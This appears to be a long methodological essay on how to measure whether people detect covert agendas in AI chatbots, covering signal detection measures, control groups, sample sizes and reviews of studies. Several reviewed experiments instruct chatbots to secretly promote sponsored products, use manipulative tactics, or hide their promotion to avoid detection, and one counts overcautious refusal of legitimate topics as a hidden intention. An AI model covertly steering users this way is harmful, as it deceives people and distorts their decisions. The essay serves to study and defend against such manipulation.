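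They also infer from high helpfulness ratings that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation, but their own figures show that some people found the agent helpful and were still suspicious. In the financial group whose agent had set tactics, 30 of 38 people called the agent helpful and 11 voiced suspicion, so at least three must have done both.

Participants who report nothing may still have noticed something. People paid a flat fee may type one line and move on, or may think a sales push too ordinary to mention. Spontaneous detection is therefore best read as a minimum for how many people noticed. Prompted detection can overstate that number, because it includes people who worked things out only when asked and people who say yes to be agreeable.

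### Hidden adverts and the meaning of "noticed"

Tang and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot for everyday jobs such as planning meals or writing a cover letter. Some used a version without adverts, some a version with unlabeled adverts, and some a version that put a small "Sponsored" link under every reply containing an advert. On average, a product came up nearly eight times per conversation, so people had plenty of chances to notice.

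In the groups that got adverts, between 67 and 88 percent of participants noticed products or brands in the replies. Fewer recognized them as advertising, so these percentages are not detection rates. One participant "did notice coursera and linkedIn but never felt it was sponsored", and assumed the chatbot had picked them because they were popular. Others took the links for references, which made the chatbot seem more trustworthy.

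The questions also helped people notice. Participants first rated the chatbot on neutrality and other qualities, then answered open questions, including one about products and brands. The researchers asked only afterward whether the chatbot had been advertising to them or trying to manipulate them. So the people who reported seeing brands had just read a question about brands, although nobody had yet mentioned advertising. Fewer might have mentioned brands if the researchers had begun by asking for general impressions.

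When the researchers asked directly, 49 percent of the participants who received replies labeled with a "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed the link. Only four people clicked on it.

The conversations can also show suspicion that no questionnaire could have prompted. About 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertising while they were using it. One wrote, "what? are you advertising products to me?" and another asked whether it was a "spokesbot". Another participant later recalled asking whether anyone was paying it to advertise and being told no. Researchers can search the transcripts from every group, including the clean one, for such questions and note the message at which suspicion first appeared.

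## Designing the comparison and scoring detection and false alarms

The savings study has four groups because participants are either warned or not, and the AI either has a covert agenda or does not. Many researchers run only some of these groups, and the information they lose depends on which groups they omit.

### What each group is for

Studies most often leave out the clean groups, in which the AI has no covert agenda. Smith and colleagues gave all their participants the same manipulative chatbot, with or without flags. Salvi and colleagues promoted a fifth of the books in every condition, and Orchinik and Rand instructed the model to persuade every participant. These designs can show whether flags, labels or warnings weaken an AI's influence, which was the main question in each case, but not whether people got better at telling a chatbot with an agenda from one without. Smith and colleagues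 did ask people what they thought the AI was trying to achieve, before revealing its hidden aim. They used the answers only for exploratory analysis, which was sensible because nobody knows how many people would have said the same of an honest chatbot.

Suppose the savings researchers drop the forewarned group that uses a clean chatbot. They find that half of the forewarned people using the Alder chatbot say it had an agenda, compared with a fifth of the naive people. The forewarned people might be better at recognizing the agenda, or they might be quicker to suspect any chatbot. The researchers can't distinguish these explanations without knowing how often forewarned people accuse a clean chatbot.

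Without the naive clean group, the researchers would know that 22 percent of forewarned people accuse an honest adviser, but not whether the warning caused those accusations. Some people report things that never happened even without prompting, like the three in ten in the British label experiment who remembered a label they had not seen.

Researchers need the naive agenda group to measure how often the chatbot steers unwarned people without their noticing, which is usually the purpose of a safety test. Without the forewarned agenda group, they can measure how much a warning reduces trust in honest advisers, but not how much it helps people detect a covert agenda.

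The clean groups also help measure how well the model persuades people. Orchinik and Rand's AI argued against whatever the participant initially believed, except for people near the middle of the scale, for whom the direction was chosen at random. Someone who gives an extreme answer tends to give a milder one the next time, even if nobody has argued with them. The researchers therefore warn that the change in answers from before the conversation to after it does not isolate the effect of persuasion, although the comparison between warned and unwarned people is sound. A group that talked with a neutral AI would have shown how much answers change without persuasion.

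Researchers should also check that the agenda groups met an agenda. In five of the about 1,500 conversations in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the model declined to persuade and offered a neutral comparison instead. Five refusals hardly matter, but if a model refused in a fifth of conversations, a fifth of the people in that group would have nothing to detect. Researchers should report how often the model refuses but keep those people in the group. A model may refuse more often with some kinds of user, so removing them would undo the random assignment.

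### Separating sensitivity from readiness to suspect

Suppose the four groups give the results below. These are new invented figures, and they replace the ones in the earlier table.

| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 20% (40 of 200) | 5% (10 of 200) | 0.80 | 1.24 |
| Forewarned | 50% (100 of 200) | 22% (44 of 200) | 0.77 | 0.39 |

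The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for studies of perception. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, apply it to any task in which people have to tell two kinds of thing apart, such as lies and truths or guilty and innocent defendants. Here, the theory assumes that every conversation leaves a person with some amount of suspicion, which varies from person to person. These amounts form one bell curve for clean conversations and another of the same width for conversations with an agenda. The second curve is centered at a higher level of suspicion if people can sense the agenda at all. A person says yes when her suspicion passes some threshold.

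A z score measures distance along such a curve. Its unit is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how spread out a curve is, and z(p) is the point that has a share p of the curve below it. So z(50%) is 0, the center, while z(20%) is −0.84 and z(5%) is −1.64. Excel gives these values with the function NORMSINV. The two measures are:

d' = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

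For the naive groups, d' is −0.84 − (−1.64), or 0.80. Only 5 percent of people with a clean chatbot pass the threshold, so the threshold lies 1.64 units above the center of their curve. With the Alder chatbot, 20 percent pass, so it lies 0.84 units above the center of theirs. The centers are therefore 0.80 units apart. The criterion c is the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the two centers, which is 1.24. A positive c means a leaning toward no, a negative c means a leaning toward yes, and a c of 0 means no leaning either way.

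For the forewarned groups, z(50%) is 0 and z(22%) is −0.77, so d' is 0.77 and c is 0.39. Detection has more than doubled, but forewarned people are no better at telling the two chatbots apart. They need much less evidence before they say yes. In the earlier invented table, d' fell from 0.61 to 0.40. Stanislaw and Todorov mention a similar result from research on juries, in which instructions about reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict but not how well they told the guilty from the innocent.

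Stanislaw and Todorov caution that subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate still mixes sensitivity with bias, and the result can be badly misleading. In the invented figures, the difference is 15 points for naive people and 28 for forewarned people, and with 200 people per group that improvement would be significant on a standard test (P = 0.02). But it arises because both rates started low. As a threshold moves down from the far upper end of a curve, the percentage above it rises slowly at first and then quickly, and the curve centered nearer the threshold gains more.

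Misinformation researchers have met this problem with Bad News, an online game that teaches people the tricks of fake news by having them spread some. After playing it, people rated false headlines as less reliable. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, describe a reanalysis of those experiments that measured bias and discrimination separately. In all but two cases, players had become more skeptical of headlines in general but no better at telling true from false. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* adds that, with the wrong selection of items, a shift in bias alone could make the game appear to work.

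One of the two exceptions was an Indian study of 1,002 people that showed everyone one set of headlines before the game and another set after it. Seabrooke and colleagues used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants but swapped the sets for half of them, and found no improvement. Perhaps the second set was easier in the first study, though the samples and recruitment also differed. The savings researchers can guard against a similar problem by having both chatbots discuss the same two funds, and by swapping the funds' names and order for half of the people in each group.

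Sensitivity and criterion can also come apart in machines. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, asked language models to judge whether a chatbot's reply contained a hidden intention, without telling them which kind to look for. OpenAI's o3 caught 48 percent of such replies and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the harmless ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 caught 98 percent and wrongly flagged 66 percent. One seems half blind and the other paranoid, but d' works out at about 1.8 for o3 and 1.6 for Claude Opus 4. Nearly all of the difference is in how readily they say yes. (Both rates are averages over ten kinds of hidden intention, so these values are rough.)

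### What d' assumes

The formula for d' assumes that the two bell curves have the same width. If the widths differ, d' can change with the criterion even when people's ability to tell the chatbots apart stays the same. This is a problem in a study of warnings, because warnings are likely to change the criterion.

Suppose suspicion varies a quarter more among people with the Alder chatbot than among people with the clean one, perhaps because the Alder chatbot pushes some people hard and others barely at all. The same four percentages then put the centers of the curves 0.59 apart for naive people and 0.77 apart for forewarned people, so the warning seems to help. If suspicion varies a quarter less with the Alder chatbot, the distances are 1.01 for naive people and 0.77 for forewarned people, so the warning seems to do harm.

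Researchers can find out which of these is true with the question that asks savers how sure they are, from 0 to 100, that the adviser had a hidden goal. A yes-or-no question isn't enough because it gives only one pair of rates per condition. With the ratings, researchers can count everyone above 10 as a yes, then everyone above 30, above 50 and so on, and each cut gives another detection rate and false-alarm rate. Plotting these pairs gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the Alder chatbot gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen person with the clean one, with ties counting as half. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination, and researchers can calculate it without assuming bell curves. If the equal-width model were right, the area would be about 0.71 for both the naive and the forewarned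 savers. Seabrooke and colleagues used the same measure for the headlines, with a seven-point scale.

Small studies can also produce a false-alarm rate of 0%, which leaves d' without a finite value because z(0%) is minus infinity. This happened in the study by Sabour and colleagues, where none of the 40 people who discussed purchases with the neutral agent volunteered a suspicion. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common correction that adds 0.5 to each group's number of yes answers and 1 to its size. With this correction, d' is about 1.2 for the agent with a hidden aim and no set tactics, which 5 of 38 people suspected. It would have been about 0.7 if one person in the neutral group had voiced a suspicion.

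### How often a suspicion is right

Sensitivity describes how well people tell the chatbots apart. Someone who has just become suspicious of an adviser would rather know how likely she is to be right, and that also depends on how many advisers have an agenda. Srivastav and colleagues give the formula, which is Bayes' rule. In the terms used here, with π for the share of conversations that have a covert agenda, it reads:

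share of suspicions that are right = (detection rate × π) / [detection rate × π + false-alarm rate × (1 − π)]

If half of the conversations have an agenda, as in the savings study, a naive person's suspicion is right 80 percent of the time and a forewarned person's 69 percent. The warning leads people to catch more agendas but makes their suspicions a little less reliable. A report of no suspicion is even weaker evidence about the chatbot. When a naive person reports nothing, there is still a 46 percent chance that the chatbot had an agenda, and when a forewarned person reports nothing, the chance is 39 percent.

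Now suppose that one conversation in a hundred has an agenda, or 100 in 10,000. Naive people would catch 20 of the 100 and wrongly suspect 495 of the other 9,900, so about 4 percent of their suspicions would be right. Forewarned people would catch 50 and wrongly suspect 2,178, so about 2 percent of their suspicions would be right.

Srivastav and colleagues show the same collapse with AI judges. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was tested on one kind of hidden intention, an overcautious refusal to discuss legitimate topics. When half of the replies contained such a refusal, GPT-4.1 missed almost none of them, and 82 percent of its flags were correct. If only 5 percent of replies contained one, the same error rates would make about 19 percent of its flags correct.

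The calculation assumes that people keep the criterion they had in the laboratory, but they may not, because anyone who thinks agendas are rare should demand more evidence. It applies best to someone who has taken a warning seriously and applies it to every chatbot. Whether 2 percent is a bad figure depends on what people do when they suspect an agenda. A regulator who investigates every complaint would spend most of their time on false ones, while a saver who responds by comparing two fees loses only a minute. A laboratory study can't show how common covert agendas are in real use, because the researchers choose how often they occur in the study.

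### Steered without noticing

A paper might report that 60 percent of naive people chose the fund the chatbot was pushing and that 20 percent detected the agenda. Readers will want to know how many people chose the fund without detecting the agenda, but they can't work that out from these two rates. The table shows two invented sets of results for the 200 naive people with the Alder chatbot. In both, 120 people choose Alder and 40 report an agenda.

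| | Chose Alder, reported no agenda | Chose Alder, reported an agenda | Chose Birch, reported no agenda | Chose Birch, reported an agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If noticing protects people | 110 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| If noticing doesn't protect them | 84 | 36 | 76 | 4 |

The group that matters most, people who chose the promoted option without noticing the promotion, has 110 people in one case and 84 in the other. Any number from 80 to 120 would fit the same two rates. Multiplying the rates (60 percent times 80 percent) gives 96 people, but that is correct only if noticing is unrelated to choosing, which is one of the things the study is designed to test. In the eBook experiment, 61.2 percent of people chose a promoted book when the chatbot promoted books without special instructions to hide it, and 22.3 percent said they had perceived any bias. So between 39 and 61 percent chose a promoted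 book without reporting bias, a range wide enough to be a good reason to publish the full table of choices and bias reports.

Not everyone who chose Alder did so because of the chatbot. In the original example, 70 of the 200 people with the clean chatbot also chose it. If 68 of those 70 reported no agenda, subtracting them from the 110 in the upper row leaves 42 people, or 21 percent of the group, whom the chatbot steered without their reporting it. This estimate is probably somewhat low, because some people who would have chosen Alder anyway noticed the push and so aren't among the 110, while people like them are still counted in the 68.

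Researchers sometimes compare people who noticed the agenda with people who didn't, to see whether noticing protects them. The comparison is weak because nobody assigned people to notice. Those who did may read more carefully and might have picked the cheaper fund with any adviser. The suspicion may also have come after the choice, since a saver who turned Alder down may decide only when asked that the adviser must have been pushing it.

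Noticing manipulation and resisting it don't always go together. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, measured both in 150 people who planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI that used manipulative tactics. Participants could flag suspect replies, but 80 percent never flagged a manipulative one. Real-time warnings that required no answer cut the rate at which people followed the AI's steering from 71.7 to 53.7 percent, but did not significantly increase flagging. With about 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest rise in flagging. Still, a researcher who counted only flags would have found no significant effect of the warnings.

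### One judgment or many

Each naive participant can give only one useful answer, because asking about a hidden goal warns them for any later conversation. A forewarned participant already has that warning, so she can judge twenty chatbots in a row, ten of them without a hidden goal, which is enough for a rough estimate of her individual d'.

Research on inattentional blindness also needs naive participants. In its best-known experiment, people count basketball passes, and about half of them miss a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Anyone who has heard about the gorilla looks for it. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, therefore recruited 25,000 people, gave each a single critical trial, and analyzed the answers as if they came from one observer, a "super subject". They also measured false alarms by including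 people who were shown nothing unexpected, which they believe nobody in their field had done before. In their largest experiment with such a group, 71 percent of the people who were shown an unexpected shape said they had noticed something, as did 7 percent of those who were shown none. That gives a sensitivity (d') of 2.01 and a bias (c) of 0.45, which means people leaned toward saying no.

Some of those who said no had noticed more than they reported. In another of the experiments, nearly 29 percent denied noticing an extra line, but when the researchers told them there had been one and asked which side it was on, 63.6 percent of them answered correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Nartker and colleagues suggest that people may deny noticing something because they doubt they could describe it. A saver might likewise say no because she couldn't name the hidden goal.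 The savings researchers could ask everyone who says no to suppose the adviser was pushing a fund and guess which one. They would need to ask people with the clean chatbot the same question, because some will guess Alder from its fee alone.

Scoring a group as if it were one observer can understate its members' sensitivity. Suppose everyone has a d' of 1, but half of them accuse readily (69 percent detection, 31 percent false alarms) and half hardly ever do (7 percent and 1 percent). Their pooled rates are 38 percent detection and 16 percent false alarms, which give a d' of only about 0.7. Morey, Pratte and Rouder (2008) show, for memory experiments, that the distortion from such pooling doesn't go away as the sample grows, and recommend hierarchical models, which estimate individuals and the group together. Those models need several judgments per person, so they work for forewarned participants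 but not for naive ones.

If a warning brings everyone's threshold to a similar level, the pooled d' can rise even though no one has become more perceptive. Calculating d' separately for each forewarned person but pooling it for the naive groups would create the same false appearance of better detection. The fair comparison uses only the first judgment from each forewarned person, pooled in the same way as the naive participants' judgments. The later judgments can show whether people improve with practice, as long as the analysis doesn't treat twenty answers from one person as answers from twenty people.

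### How many people

Researchers in this field usually base sample sizes on the detection rate, which is the easiest outcome to study. The figures below are for 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level, which means a study has an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference of the stated size and a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none.

| What the study has to tell apart | People per group |
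|---|---|
| Detection rates of 20% and 35% | 138 |
| False-alarm rates of 5% and 10% | 435 |
| A 30-point rise in detection (20% to 50%) and a 15-point rise in false alarms (5% to 20%) | about 215 |
| A d' of 0.8 and a d' of 1.3 | about 330 |
| A d' of 0.8 and a d' of 1.1 | about 900 |

The top two rows compare two groups, and the other rows require all four. A team that bases its sample size on detection and recruits 138 people per group would find an increase in false alarms from 5 to 10 percent only about a third of the time. It might then report that the warning "did not increase false alarms", even though the study had little chance of finding an increase.

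The bottom three rows are interactions, which test whether the warning changes one difference more than another. These tests need more people because chance affects four rates instead of two. Even 200 per group, as in the savings study, is not many. The difference between the d' values of 0.80 and 0.77 has a margin of error of 0.44 either way, so the warning could have made people noticeably better or worse at telling the chatbots apart. The drop in the criterion, 0.86 with a margin of 0.22, is much more certain. The warning therefore made people more ready to suspect, but its effect on sensitivity remains unknown.

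Seabrooke and colleagues needed only 147 people to look for a fairly small effect, because each person rated headlines both before and after the game. Naive participants can't serve as their own comparison in this way. Shrinking the clean groups is a poor way to save money, because false alarms are rare among naive people, so their rate is hard to estimate precisely on the z scale. With 400 naive people, assigning 300 to the Alder chatbot and 100 to the clean group makes the margin of error on d' about a quarter wider than an even split would.

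### Preregistration and dropout

Suspicion can be scored in several ways, and each gives a different result. A researcher could count anyone above 50 on the sureness scale, or anyone above 30. She could accept "it wanted me to spend more" as a detection or require the word Alder. Preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting data, stops her from choosing after she has seen which version favors the warning. For a covert-agenda study, the plan should name the question that supplies the detection rate and give the coding rules, exclusions and sample size. It should also say whether the main test concerns detection, d' or the number of people steered without noticing. Salvi and colleagues preregistered the prediction that warnings and labels would reduce the chatbot's success, and then had to report that the reduction was not significant.

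The plan should also cover people who drop out after being assigned to a group. In Orchinik and Rand's first experiment, only about 1 percent dropped out, whether or not they were warned. In the second, dropout rates were higher and differed more between groups. The largest gap, between people who read the specific warning and those who read none, was close to significant (P = 0.064). The researchers repeated their overall analysis without the specific-warning group and got nearly the same result. That check is useful, but it leaves the smaller gap between the general warning and no warning. Also, finding no significant difference in dropout doesn't prove that the same kinds of people stayed in each group.

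A stricter method is to calculate how much the missing people could change the result. Suppose that 20 of the 200 forewarned savers with the Alder chatbot leave, and half of the remaining 180 report an agenda. The true detection rate is 55 percent if all 20 would have reported one, and 45 percent if none would have. A conclusion that holds at both rates doesn't depend on guesses about who left. False alarm rates are often more sensitive to missing people, because a few more reports can double a rate of 5 percent.

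Researchers can also design the study to make dropout more even between the groups. Naive participants can read a neutral text as long as the warning, so that boredom causes similar dropout in both groups. Asking about trust in AI before assigning participants to groups, as Orchinik and Rand did, lets researchers check whether the most distrustful people left more often. Some participants will quit mid-chat because they sense that the adviser is pushing them. They have arguably detected the agenda, and an optional question on the exit screen, "Why did you stop?", would let researchers count at least some of them.

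## How a warning changes detection and false alarms

None of the AI experiments described so far included all four groups of the savings study. Some compared warned with unwarned people, and others compared a chatbot with an agenda to a neutral one. Their results show how often people report an agenda with and without a warning, but not whether warned people are better at recognizing one or just more suspicious. The best evidence on that question comes from research on lies, fraudulent emails and fake videos.

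### The eBook experiment

Salvi and colleagues recruited 2,012 Americans who read eBooks in a typical week and had each of them choose one title from a catalog of 5,495. The researchers secretly designated as sponsored a random fifth of the books each person saw. Because sponsorship was random, sponsored books were no better than the others on average, and someone who chose a book at random, or guessed at random that a book was sponsored, would land on a sponsored one about 20 percent of the time.

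The study had five groups of about 400 participants. One group used an ordinary search page, and the other four used a chatbot running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b.

| Group | Said they noticed bias | Accuracy of those who did | Detection score | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed sponsored books first | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% | 22.4% |
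| Chatbot that showed a sponsored book first but described all books neutrally | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books and not say so | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% | 61.2% |
| Promoting chatbot, with a briefing and "Sponsored" labels | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% | 55.5% |
| Promoting chatbot with instructions to be subtle and avoid detection | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% | 40.7% |

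After choosing a book, participants answered the question "Did you notice any bias in the AI shopping assistant recommendations?" Those who said yes then ticked the books the assistant had seemed to favor, from a list of everything it had recommended to them. Someone who ticked two books, one of them sponsored, got a detection score of 50 percent. Anyone who said no scored zero. The figures of 17.9, 35.1 and 9.5 percent are averages of these scores.

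The detection rate as defined here is closer to the 22.3 percent of participants who said they had noticed bias than to the 17.9 percent score, which is not a hit rate. However, "bias" is broader than "hidden goal" and would also cover a chatbot that seemed to recommend too many thrillers. The 17.9 percent score also doesn't account for sponsored books that participants missed. The chatbot promoted a new one with every search, and a participant who saw four and ticked only one would still score 100 percent. The share of people who correctly named at least one sponsored book must lie between 17.9 and 22.3 percent.

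Most unwarned people never reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting. The warned group scored higher mainly because more of them, 39.9 percent, reported bias. If they had identified the books no more accurately than the unwarned group, their score would still have been about 32 percent (39.9 percent times 80.1 percent), so roughly 14 of the 17 points gained came from more people noticing the bias. The rise in accuracy from 80.1 to 87.3 percent could be chance. Instructions to hide the promotion worked mostly by stopping people from noticing anything.

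This suggests that the savings researchers would gain little from helping suspicious people pick between Alder and Birch, because the people who miss the agenda are the ones who never become suspicious. But ticking a book on a list is easier than naming a goal in one's own words, so the result doesn't mean that anyone who senses an agenda can say what it is.

Even in the warned group, 60 percent said they had noticed no bias, although they had read that the chatbot would promote some books and then shopped with "Sponsored" labels on display. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people registered the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. The question may also partly explain the result, because a shopper who knows that a book is sponsored may regard the sales talk as advertising rather than bias. Since the promotion was disclosed, the 39.9 percent who reported bias were calling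 an open promotion biased rather than detecting a covert agenda.

### Was the difference due to the warning?

The warned and unwarned groups came from separate experiments, so participants weren't randomly assigned between them. The methods section by Salvi and colleagues describes random assignment to "one of five treatment conditions", but the first experiment ended on January 26, 2026, and the warned group didn't start until February 9. Both experiments recruited from the same site under the same rules, and the two-week gap seems unlikely to explain the rise in reports of bias from 22.3 to 39.9 percent.

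In the second experiment, 39.9 percent of the warned group reported bias, against 14.6 percent of the group whose chatbot was hiding its promotion. But the groups differed in the briefing, the labels and the chatbot's instructions, so the 25-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the briefing.

Before shopping, all participants rated their agreement with the statement "I am concerned that AI systems may influence my decisions more than I realize." That is close to a general warning, even though the participants were supposed to be naive. It can't have made them very quick to suspect bias, since only about one in ten reported it in the two groups without active promotion, but it could have raised detection slightly in every group.

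The larger gap in the evidence is on false alarms. The neutral chatbot comes closest to a clean condition. Its instructions were to ignore sponsorship, and it described sponsored and other books in practically the same style, but the sponsored book still came first. The 43 people who accused it ticked sponsored books nearly twice as often as chance would predict, so some of them had probably noticed the order.

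Using 10.7 percent as a rough false-alarm rate gives a sensitivity (d') of about 0.5 for unwarned people with the promoting chatbot and about 0.2 for those with the chatbot that hid its promotion. Both values are low. People could barely tell the chatbot that hid its promotion from one that wasn't trying to sell them a book, and the difference between the 14.6 percent detection rate and the 10.7 percent false-alarm rate is small enough to be chance. But the chatbot that hid its promotion also sold fewer sponsored books than the promoting chatbot.

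The same calculation isn't possible for warned people, because no warned group used a chatbot without instructions to promote. If there had been such a group and 23 percent of it had reported bias, warned and unwarned people would have been equally sensitive, and the whole rise in detection would have come from a greater readiness to suspect bias. A lower rate would mean that the briefing and labels helped people tell the two kinds of chatbot apart. A warning could quite possibly raise false alarms from about 11 to 23 percent, so the published figures are compatible with either explanation.

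Measuring false alarms among warned participants requires a group that is warned but uses a chatbot with no covert agenda. This would be awkward when the warning is a label on promoted content, since that chatbot would have nothing to label. When the warning is a briefing that the chatbot "may" promote some books, researchers would need to add just one group, which would get the same briefing but use a chatbot that promotes nothing.

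### Flagging messages during the chat

Poonsiriwong and colleagues let participants use a small flag icon during the conversation to mark any message they thought was manipulative. Each of the 150 participants read 28 messages from the AI, ten of which followed a script that called for a manipulative tactic. The five tactics were flattery, favoring a brand, claiming human experiences, bringing up a topic nobody had asked about, and encouraging something harmful. OpenAI's GPT-4o worded the messages to fit each conversation.

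The researchers assigned 30 people to each of five groups. Two groups read a briefing on the five tactics beforehand, and participants in one of these also had to write their own manipulative message. Two others got no briefing but saw a cartoon dog beside the chat. The dog barked and named the suspected tactic whenever a separate AI model detected one. The last group had neither the briefing nor the dog.

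| Group | Manipulative messages flagged | Times people followed the AI's steer |
|---|---|---|
| No briefing, no alerts | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Alerts that people could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Alerts that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

People who had read a briefing flagged only 10.0 percent of manipulative messages, though this was nearly three times the 3.7 percent flagged by people who had no help. The differences in flagging across the five groups fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059), and with 30 people per group, the 6.3-point gap has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The averages also depend heavily on a minority of participants who flagged many messages.

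The two rows for live alerts are weak evidence about detection, because participants may see little point in flagging a message after an alert has named its tactic. People who have just typed a reply to the alert have even less reason to flag the message, which might explain why that group flagged almost nothing. Researchers who combine a detector with a reporting button should tell participants whether to flag messages that the detector has already caught.

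The group with no help was not fully naive either, because its members always had a button for reporting manipulative messages, which suggested that there might be some. They probably had more reason to be suspicious than ordinary chatbot users, yet they flagged about one manipulative message in 27.

Each participant also read 18 messages with no scripted tactic, 2,700 across the study, which could serve as a control within every conversation. Two of the researchers checked a random 150 messages without knowing the script, and each found a tactic in only 2 of the 99 that were supposed to be harmless. But the paper doesn't report how often participants flagged harmless messages. If briefed participants also flagged three times as many of those, the briefing only made them more willing to flag any message. The researchers could check this with data they already have.

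Participants' ratings afterwards are weak evidence that the briefing didn't make people generally more suspicious of the AI. Asked how present such tactics had been, on a scale from 1 to 7, the group with no help gave an average rating of 3.51 and the group with the briefing and writing exercise gave 3.55. General suspicion should have raised the rating, but a modest increase could easily go undetected in groups of 30.

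The paper does report the detector's false alarms. Among participants who could dismiss its alerts, it flagged an average of 4.1 of the 18 harmless messages and missed 1.3 of the 10 manipulative ones, judged against the script. Nearly a third of its alerts were therefore wrong, and a participant who noticed this might reasonably have stopped taking them seriously. This makes an inaccurate detector a poor test of what warnings can do, although any product sold to the public will also make mistakes.

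Participants flagged 14 percent of the messages in which the AI claimed a human experience, such as remembering the smell of bread, but only 4 percent of the flattery and 2 percent of the unrequested topics. Claims of human experience are plainly odd coming from a machine, and an adviser with a covert agenda never has to say anything that strange. The ten messages in this study also didn't share a hidden goal, so participants had no larger pattern to notice. The results apply to spotting individual tactics and may not apply to working out an adviser's hidden goal over a whole conversation.

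### Accusing an innocent chatbot

Like the other studies of warnings described earlier, the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues and in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* had no clean condition with an honest chatbot. The live flags that Smith and colleagues tested led people to rate the advice as more biased and the chatbot as less ethical, reliable and well-intentioned. Those judgments were correct because the chatbot had a harmful aim, but the same flags might have led people to misjudge an honest chatbot in the same way. Smith and colleagues note more generally that badly calibrated warnings could make people too skeptical of AI.

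An older experiment comes closer to testing this, although it was about expectations rather than covert agendas. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness, empathy and effectiveness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) had 310 people talk with a mental health chatbot. They first told some participants that it had caring motives, some that it had no motives and the rest that it had manipulative motives. These descriptions did not change how the chatbot worked. Afterwards, 88 percent of the first group thought it was caring, 79 percent of the second thought it had no motives, and 44 percent of the third thought it was manipulative.

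The 44 percent amounts to a false-alarm rate after a false warning. In the neutral group, at most 21 percent could have seen manipulation, because the other 79 percent saw no motives at all. A sentence or two of description therefore raised false alarms by at least 23 percentage points. This increase can't reflect greater sensitivity, because no version of the chatbot was manipulative.

But more than half of the people who read the false warning rejected it, presumably because the conversation gave them no sign of manipulation. A claim of bad motives was also less persuasive than a claim of good ones. The savings study would probably see a smaller effect, because its warning says only that the adviser "may" have an agenda. The chatbots in the false-warning study were primitive by current standards. Some participants used one built on GPT-3, and others used a rule-based program in the style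 of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot. Someone who doubts that such a program could manipulate anybody might believe the same warning about a modern model.

### Suspicion and lies

Psychologists have studied warnings for much longer with human liars than with AI. In *Effects of actual deception and suspiciousness of deception on interpersonal perceptions*, Toris and DePaulo (1984) staged job interviews in which some applicants presented themselves honestly and others did not. They led some interviewers to expect deception. This is the same four-group design as the savings study, with applicants in place of chatbots. The interviewers who expected deception saw applicants as more deceptive overall, but were no better at telling the dishonest ones from the honest ones.

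Kim and Levine (2011), in *The effect of suspicion on deception detection accuracy*, tested two explanations for why suspicion so often fails to improve accuracy. One is that moderate suspicion helps, but experiments tend to induce too little or too much. The other is that suspicion makes people better at judging lies but worse at judging truths. Their results favored the second explanation. As people grew more suspicious, they caught more lies but also disbelieved more honest statements, so their overall accuracy changed little.

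This is a reason to report more than the percentage of correct judgments. In the first invented table for the savings study, naive participants were right 55 percent of the time across both chatbots, and forewarned participants were right 57.5 percent of the time. A reader who saw only those figures would conclude that the warning had done almost nothing, although it had made people far more suspicious and their sensitivity had fallen.

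How much of this applies to chatbots depends on what users can notice. People judging a liar often rely on the face and voice, which offer few dependable clues. A text chat has neither, so on that count a chatbot's agenda should be harder to detect. But a lie may take only one sentence, whereas a chatbot built to sell Alder has to keep finding reasons to praise it. The evidence builds up over the conversation, and the user can reread it. Interviewers in the job interviews could ask questions, as chatbot users can, but suspicion did not make them more accurate, so a forewarned saver may not know what to ask.

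### Suspicion and fraudulent emails

Research on phishing, in which criminals send emails disguised as messages from a bank or an employer, gives a more encouraging result. In *Phishing for the Truth*, Parsons, McCormac and colleagues (2013) asked 117 people to play an office worker handling 50 emails, some genuine and some fraudulent. Only half knew the study was about phishing. Those who knew handled the fraudulent emails significantly better and took longer over their decisions. The researchers checked whether the informed participants were simply readier to call an email fraudulent, and found that they were better at telling the two kinds apart.

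Here, a warning did raise sensitivity, probably because a fraudulent email often contains evidence that a busy person overlooks but a careful reader can find, such as a misspelled sender's address or a link to the wrong website. An interviewer who watches an applicant more closely mostly finds nervousness, which honest applicants show too.

Covert agendas sometimes leave evidence that participants can check. The savings study displays both funds' fees, so a forewarned participant has good reason to ask why the adviser keeps praising the one that costs five times as much. Poonsiriwong and colleagues included a similar test. Their AI spoke more warmly of one real Paris hotel than of another nearby, although the favored hotel had lower ratings and a higher price, and participants could look up both hotels. Half of the people with no help chose the favored hotel, compared with 13 percent of those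 who got alerts they could dismiss. This was one decision in a small study, and it measured choice rather than detection, but the result fits the idea that a warning helps most when it leads people to evidence they can check.

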